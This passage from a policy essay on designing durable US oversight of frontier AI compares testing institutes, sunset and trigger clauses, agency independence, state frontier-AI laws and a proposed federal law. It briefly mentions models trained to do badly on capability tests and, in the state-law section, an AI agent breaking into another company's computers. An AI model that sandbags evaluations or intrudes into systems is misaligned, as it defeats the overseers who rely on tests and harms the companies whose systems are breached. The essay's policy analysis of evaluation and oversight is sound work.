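Britain's AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under a Conservative government. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. It too changed its name in 2025, and narrowed its focus to security and serious harms, but it continued testing models and publishing research. It has more than 100 technical staff and about eight times the American center's budget, although most leading AI companies are American.

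Britain changed governments without disrupting its institute, which suggests that the American trouble comes from politics rather than from the nature of such institutes. But the British institute has no legal power to demand access. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had not given the institute the early access they had promised. Companies have cooperated more since then, but they can still stop.

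| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Who chooses its head | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 143 | $22 million in 1995, about $47 million in today's money | Bipartisan board of members of Congress | Closed since 1995; its law remains |
| GAO | More than 3,000 | About $800 million | President, from candidates Congress suggests, with Senate approval | Investigating; hearing on its AI report due in 2027 |
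| CRS | About 600 | About $135 million | Librarian of Congress | Working |
| CBO | About 275 | About $70 million | Leaders of the House and Senate | Working |
| CAISSI | Small; many departures | $10 million | Commerce Department | No permanent head; model reports stopped |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million | Science department | Testing models and publishing |

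### Ignored, defunded or captured

Agencies sometimes ignore expert advice. In December 2023 GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance on AI that federal law already required. The budget office agreed, but five months later GAO still listed the recommendation as open. Overall, GAO says agencies carry out 70 to 80 percent of its recommendations within four years. Most of those are modest changes to existing programs, and agencies would probably be less likely to carry out a recommendation to restrain a popular industry. Advice that is ignored at first can still be useful later. The law came five years after the lie-detector study, which would have been no use if OTA had begun it in the year Congress wanted to act.

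The risk of losing funding is more serious, as OTA's history shows. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, after GAO found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld funds. The final spending law kept the budget roughly level. GAO had defenders in both parties because it works for many committees and its reports help members of either party criticize a president. An AI office that served only the committees already interested in AI would have fewer defenders.

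Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the center as industry's primary point of contact for testing, and an office that depends on companies' goodwill has reason not to offend them. Its partner Scale has a more direct conflict, because Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025 and a government benchmark might be used to judge Meta's models. However, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions secret from developers. OTA guarded against capture by putting opponents on the same advisory panel and letting none of them control the text. That would work for AI too, if the panel included people who don't hope for a job at a leading developer.

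### What the companies know

The hardest objection is that the companies know most about their own models, so a government body will learn only what they choose to tell it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by testers they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. GAO's covert tests are an exception, because they used chatbots that are open to anyone. Covert testing doesn't work for models that a company hasn't released or uses only for its own research.

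Five legal powers would do most to close the gap.

- Access to models above a set level of capability, before release and before wide use inside the company. It would have to include versions without the training that makes a model refuse requests, since testers otherwise learn how well it refuses and not what it can do.
- Access to records, including the results of internal tests that went badly, and the right to question employees under oath.
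- Compulsory reports of serious incidents within days, and of near misses. In aviation, NASA has collected near-miss reports since 1976, and pilots who report promptly usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations.
- Protection for employees who report problems to the body directly.
- A duty on the body itself to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

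The 2023 order contained a weak form of the reporting duty, and the AI Safety Board that senators proposed in September 2026 would have had early access and received incident reports. The publication duty gets less attention, but without it a president friendly to the companies could keep Congress from learning what the testers found.

Companies would object that officials might leak trade secrets or let foreign spies steal a model. That risk is real, and it is a reason to test models on the company's own premises or in secure government facilities. Companies could also reasonably ask for a time limit on testing, like the 30-day window in Trump's order.

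Legal access to AI models would not be enough without skilled people to examine them. Developers can pay experienced researchers several times a federal salary, and as of June, the House bill capped the number of technical experts the center could hire. Even with full legal access, an office with $10 million a year could not examine every leading model thoroughly.

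## Rules and regulators that outlast a change of attitude

Legal powers and skilled staff help only if a regulator still has them after politicians change their minds about the industry. A steady institution's knowledge, powers and effort do not depend on how lawmakers currently feel about the industry, and it can still change its rules when the evidence changes.

The second half of that definition excludes rules that last only because nobody can change them. One example is a 1986 law that gave weaker protection to emails more than 180 days old, because people then rarely left messages on a company's server for so long. The House voted 419 to 0 to correct this in 2016, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

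Oversight can stay steady while voters have a say in it. Elected officials should decide how much risk the country accepts, but they should not be able to change a test result or excuse one company from a rule that binds the others.

An agency under an industry's influence can also be very predictable. Under presidents of both parties, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 Max's design on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This kind of capture does not meet the definition because the agency gets its knowledge from the company it supervises.

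### One agency, two Congresses

A hypothetical agency has only one rule, that before releasing an AI model, a developer must repair it if it completes more than 20 of 100 standard hacking tasks. Under a hostile Congress, a company submits a model that completes 12. Criminals using another AI system have just shut down several hospitals, and senators want the agency to block the new model. Four years later, Congress is deferential. The company submits a model that completes 31, and a committee chair complains that repairs will hand the market to China.

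A steady agency lets the company release the first model and makes it repair the second, so it disappoints both Congresses. Either Congress can change the number 20 by passing a law. The agency can also propose a different number if the tasks turn out to be poor predictors of real attacks, but a senator can't change the agency's decision by calling its director.

Suppose the deferential Congress cuts the agency's budget from $60 million to $20 million, and most of the testers leave to work for developers. After the next attack, a hostile Congress raises the budget to $120 million, but hiring and training take two years, so the agency has to guess during the months when its advice matters most. This correction is late and strong, the combination that kept the gap swinging in the delayed-correction example. The agency's staff and budget therefore need protection as well as its judgment.

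### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. A review clause leaves the law in force but requires someone to reconsider it by a set date.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) argues for using sunset clauses more often, especially for new risks. People tend to overestimate a danger after seeing vivid images of it, and politicians can seldom resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act immediately and postpone the long-term commitment until the fear has faded and more is known. It also gives lobbyists a reason to be honest, since they will need the same legislators again at renewal. Gersen compares temporary laws to venture capital, where investors fund a new company in stages and can stop if it disappoints them.

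The idea is as old as the Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that the limit would force Congress to debate the army regularly and vote on it in public.

The best-known modern sunset is in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target, and the agencies also gathered many Americans' messages in the process. Congress adopted it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines led to changes, including 56 in the 2024 renewal, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), though supporters and critics disagreed about what those had achieved. The same year, a House proposal to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans'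 messages failed on a 212–212 tie. In *FISA Section 702*, EPIC, a privacy group that wants reform, cites tens of thousands of improper FBI searches, including searches for protesters and a state court judge.

In 2026 the deadline did not force a decision. After several short extensions, the House passed a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate. A group of Republicans held out for a warrant requirement. Democrats who had supported the law turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist with a background in housing finance, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. The House rejected another short extension on June 11, and the law expired the next day for the first time. DiMolfetta (2026) had expected this in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Trump then said he would not approve a renewal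 unless Congress also passed his unrelated election bill.

Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702 of FISA. Yet by mid-July nobody was in a hurry to renew it, partly because the surveillance continued (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026). A transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), so the real deadline is March 17, 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress. Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms.

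None of these disputes was about whether the surveillance works. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* suggests why. It models renewal as a choice between the temporary law and the permanent law that would apply if it expired, so renewal depends on whether key legislators would accept that permanent law. Without Section 702, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. Some members find that acceptable, and a few prefer it.

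Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the Food and Drug Administration hire reviewers, under a law that Congress has renewed every five years. If the law lapsed, the agency would have to lay off reviewers and companies would wait longer for approval, so both want it renewed. Critics complain that the arrangement lets the companies help negotiate the agency's performance goals.

Sunset clauses can also let a useful law lapse or fail to end an unnecessary one. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The terrorism insurance program of 2002 was supposed to last three years, but Congress has renewed it four times. Gersen doubts that it was needed even in 2002, because the private market had largely recovered by the time Congress acted.

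Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets do not generally give legislators better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that this is convincing for tax law but not for every kind of law. AI seems closer to Gersen's case, since lawmakers can expect to know much more in three years. But Gersen warns that temporary laws are especially risky when majorities are unstable, because a later majority with different views will decide whether to renew them. Control of the Senate has just changed, so that warning applies to any AI law passed in 2027.

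### Duties that wait for a measurement

A trigger brings a duty into force when a stated, measurable condition is met. Legislators can agree on the duty in a calm year, and it takes effect later without another vote.

Banking law has a strong example. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. In 1991 Congress took away much of that choice. Regulators must now impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falls below fixed levels, and must generally close the bank within 90 days once capital drops to 2 percent of its assets.

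The weakness is in how capital is measured. GAO found in 2011 that reported capital tends to fall only after a bank is in serious trouble. Silicon Valley Bank officially counted as well capitalized shortly before it collapsed in 2023, because accounting rules let it leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its reported capital.

Opponents can also remove a trigger before it operates. The 2010 health care law created a board to propose Medicare savings if the program's chief actuary projected that costs would grow faster than a target. The proposals would have taken effect unless Congress replaced them. Projected growth stayed below the target, no president appointed any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018.

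The usual trigger for AI rules is the amount of computing used to train a model. This is easy to measure and known before release, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing, so a fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the dangerous ones. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Incidents are hard to dispute, but they come after someone has suffered harm.

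The organization that does the measuring should not gain from the result. A developer benefits from a low score, and an agency that wants a bigger budget may benefit from a high one. Two separate measurements, using a method published in advance, would make it harder for either to bias the result.

### Leaving details to an agency

Congress can also set a goal and let an agency choose and revise the numbers. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common pollutants to levels that protect public health, and to review those limits every five years. The agency has repeatedly tightened its limits on fine particles without a new statute. But a review date works only if somebody can enforce it. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut it by 90 percent after a court had ordered a review.

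In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress has clearly given an agency discretion, judges must still respect it, but they decide the limits of that discretion.

This could make regulation steadier in one respect. Under the old doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission placed broadband companies under strict rules in 2015, lifted the rules in 2017 and tried to restore them in 2024, all under the same statute. In January 2025, an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the 2024 rules, so future commissions can no longer easily reverse the policy with each new president.

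The ruling also makes it harder for an agency to apply an old law to a technology Congress didn't foresee, so the wording of a new AI law matters more. A law telling the commerce secretary to "ensure that AI is safe" would invite years of litigation over what that covers. Congress would do better to direct the secretary to set, by rule, the test scores above which a developer must repair a model before release, and to revise them every year. A judge could see from that wording that Congress left the choice of scores to the secretary.

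### Fixed terms and separate funding

Delegating power to an agency does not stop a president from pressuring it. The traditional protections are long terms for the agency's leaders, limits on dismissing them, and funding that Congress does not vote on each year.

The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, has all three. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". It covers its costs from its own income. In 1981, under its chair Paul Volcker, it pushed interest rates to nearly 20 percent to stop inflation. Farmers drove tractors to its headquarters in protest, but the Fed kept its policy, and inflation fell from more than 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983.

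Congress copied parts of this design in 2010 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. The bureau had one director with a five-year term and drew its money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court ended the director's protection from dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. In 2025 Trump's acting director told staff to stop most work and declined to draw the next installment of funding. Congress cut the funding limit by almost half that year. Separate funding shielded the bureau from annual budget fights, but not from a president who wanted it to do less or a Congress prepared to change the law.

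On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled out most of this approach in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that anyone who writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them for the government uses the president's power, so the president must be free to dismiss that person. He also argued that independent agencies do not escape politics, since they often end up more obedient to Congress. On this view, voters can hold someone responsible only if a president controls the officials. The argument has force, but it assumes that voters notice how presidents use that control, and few will choose a president based on the dismissal of an AI safety official.

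Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Congress would have created some agencies without the protection. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) sees this as a sign of further lawsuits over what powers such agencies can keep.

The Federal Reserve remained an exception. The same day, the justices ruled 5 to 4 that Governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud without giving her proper notice or a chance to respond. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) bases the exception on a tradition of independent central banks that began before the Constitution.

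Letting a federal institution expire has proved costly before. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, then created a second bank in 1816 because of financial instability after the War of 1812. Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the second bank's charter in 1832, and a long series of panics followed before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

Congress cannot simply put an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve, because the Supreme Court majority said the exception for the Fed does not let Congress give the central bank new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers pass that test.

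But under the *Slaughter* opinion, Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and the Supreme Court contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI law could therefore let a body that answers to Congress, like GAO, test, investigate and publish its findings, while an agency under the president issues the orders. A president could still refuse to act on a finding but could not easily keep senators from reading it.

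### Investigating every serious incident

Aviation has the best-developed example of such a body. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and recommends changes, but it doesn't regulate airlines. Lawyers generally can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies and crews have less reason to hide what happened. Because the board is permanent, it already has trained investigators when a crash draws Congress's attention.

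In January 2025 an army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the National Transportation Safety Board reported that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since late 2021. It urged the FAA to restrict a helicopter route, and the FAA did. The FAA already had the data on those near misses, which is a good reason to separate the investigator from the regulator.

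Congress can still ignore what investigators find. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the board blamed the captain's wrong response to a stall warning. Congress acted on several of the board's concerns, including fatigue, but the best-known part of its 2010 law required most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying, even though both pilots in the crash had more than that.

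The government has tried the aviation model for computer security. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from agencies and technology companies. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board called the company's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. No statute required the board. A statute does require the aviation board, but Trump still dismissed its vice chair in May 2025. After *Slaughter*, an AI board would be safer from such dismissals as part of the legislative branch, with no power to punish anyone.

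### State laws as a second source

States elect their officials at different times and often choose different parties, so attitudes rarely shift in all of them at once. Three states have laws on the most capable AI models.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish safety plans. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. California and New York set the threshold for "large" at $500 million in annual revenue.

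California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York gives them 72 hours. A company subject to both rules will probably write one report to meet New York's deadline, so the strictest state can set the practice everywhere. But most kinds of incident count in California only if they involve death or injury, so an AI agent breaking into another company's computers may not qualify.

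California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies of this size, so the laws depend more on publicity than on fines. Illinois goes further than either state on verification. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's law also has a useful review clause that requires a state department to recommend each year, beginning in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

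Rules are more likely to survive if several states have them. If, hypothetically, each of the three states had a 30 percent chance of gutting its law within four years, and the chances were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. The real chances are not independent, because the same companies lobby in all three capitals. A federal law could also cancel all three laws at once.

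### Whether federal law should override the states

Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable case. A developer releases the same model in every state, so Californian legislators in effect make rules for people in Texas who never voted for them. Dealing with fifty definitions of an incident would take up lawyers' time without making anyone safer. Small companies have the most trouble with such differences, though the three frontier laws apply their main duties only to large ones. Federal national security agencies also have information about threats that no state has.

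The main objection is that there is no general federal AI safety law to replace the states' laws. The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones.

Mortgage lending shows how overriding state laws can weaken protections for borrowers. Several states passed laws against predatory lending in the years before the 2008 crisis. In 2004, the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from many of these laws without adding equally strong rules of its own. Congress narrowed the regulator's power to grant such exemptions in 2010, after the crisis.

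Car emissions law offers a compromise between a single national standard and separate rules in every state. Under the Clean Air Act, California may seek permission to set stricter standards than the federal ones, and other states may adopt California's but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face two sets of rules at most. The arrangement lasted for decades, but in 2025 Congress and Trump revoked permission for California's newest standards, and California sued.

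For AI, Congress could override state rules only on the specific duties the federal law covers, such as the form and deadline of an incident report, and leave states free to act on everything else. Companies would then have one reporting form, and states could still respond to dangers that Congress had not considered.

### One federal design

The following design combines these devices in a single law.

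| Part of the law | When it starts | Who measures or reviews | If Congress cuts the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, incident and near-miss reports, protection for employees who report problems | 90 days after enactment | Commerce Department | The duties continue, and companies also send reports to the states |
| Government access to new models | 90 days after enactment | Federal testing center, within 45 days | Outside laboratories do the tests |
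| Repairs before release | When a model passes a published danger level | The center and an outside laboratory, separately | One laboratory's result is enough |
| Investigation of serious incidents | With the first report | A board that answers to Congress | Fewer investigations, but the reports still exist |
| Override of matching state rules | 90 days after enactment | GAO reports every two years | Ends if the center misses its deadlines for six months |

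The reporting duties start at once because they cost little and don't depend on forecasts of what AI will do. They also produce the evidence for the other rules. Repairs are required only after a trigger because a mistaken order could keep a harmless product off the market. The Commerce Department would revise the danger levels every year, and anyone harmed by a missed revision could sue to force one.

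Developers would pay for the testing through fees proportional to revenue, but they should not choose their testers. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom factories picked and paid often reported pollution just under the legal limit. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

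The override of state laws would expire on September 30, 2031, but the rest of the law would stay in force. If the whole law were set to expire, its opponents could end it by doing nothing. Instead, the companies would have to ask Congress to renew the override, and the public would stay protected during the debate. The date also falls outside an election year, unlike the surveillance deadline in 2026.

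The budget clause works similarly. If a deferential Congress underfunded the testing center, the state laws that companies dislike would return, giving companies a reason to defend its funding. Underfunding the center would not let a hostile Congress stop new models, because the laboratories and the 45-day limit would remain.

Many Republicans would reject the limited override, and some Democrats would reject any override. A later Congress could also repeal the whole law, though under current Senate practice that would normally take 60 votes. The president could dismiss the head of the testing center at any time, which is why a separate laboratory and a board outside the president's control matter.

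### When a steady body is wrong

The Federal Reserve shows how a steady institution can persist in a mistake. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban unfair mortgage lending. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair until 2006, doubted that new rules would help and trusted lenders to protect their own interests. The Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Its independence protected this deference to lenders through 14 years of warnings, whereas a more political agency might have given in to angry borrowers sooner.

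Congress can always overrule an agency, but that is a weak safeguard because the agency exists partly to make up for how seldom Congress acts. Making errors visible early is more useful. If a testing center publishes its methods and results, outside researchers can repeat the tests and show that the danger level is set too high or too low. Near-miss reports would also show harm building up in areas the center had decided were safe.

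A second body with its own information and power to act gives better protection. State officials saw the bad mortgages before Washington did, and some states had already passed laws against them when the federal regulator exempted national banks from those laws. This is a strong reason to keep any federal override of state AI laws narrow, even if the federal regulator is good, because nobody will know in advance which of its judgments are mistaken.
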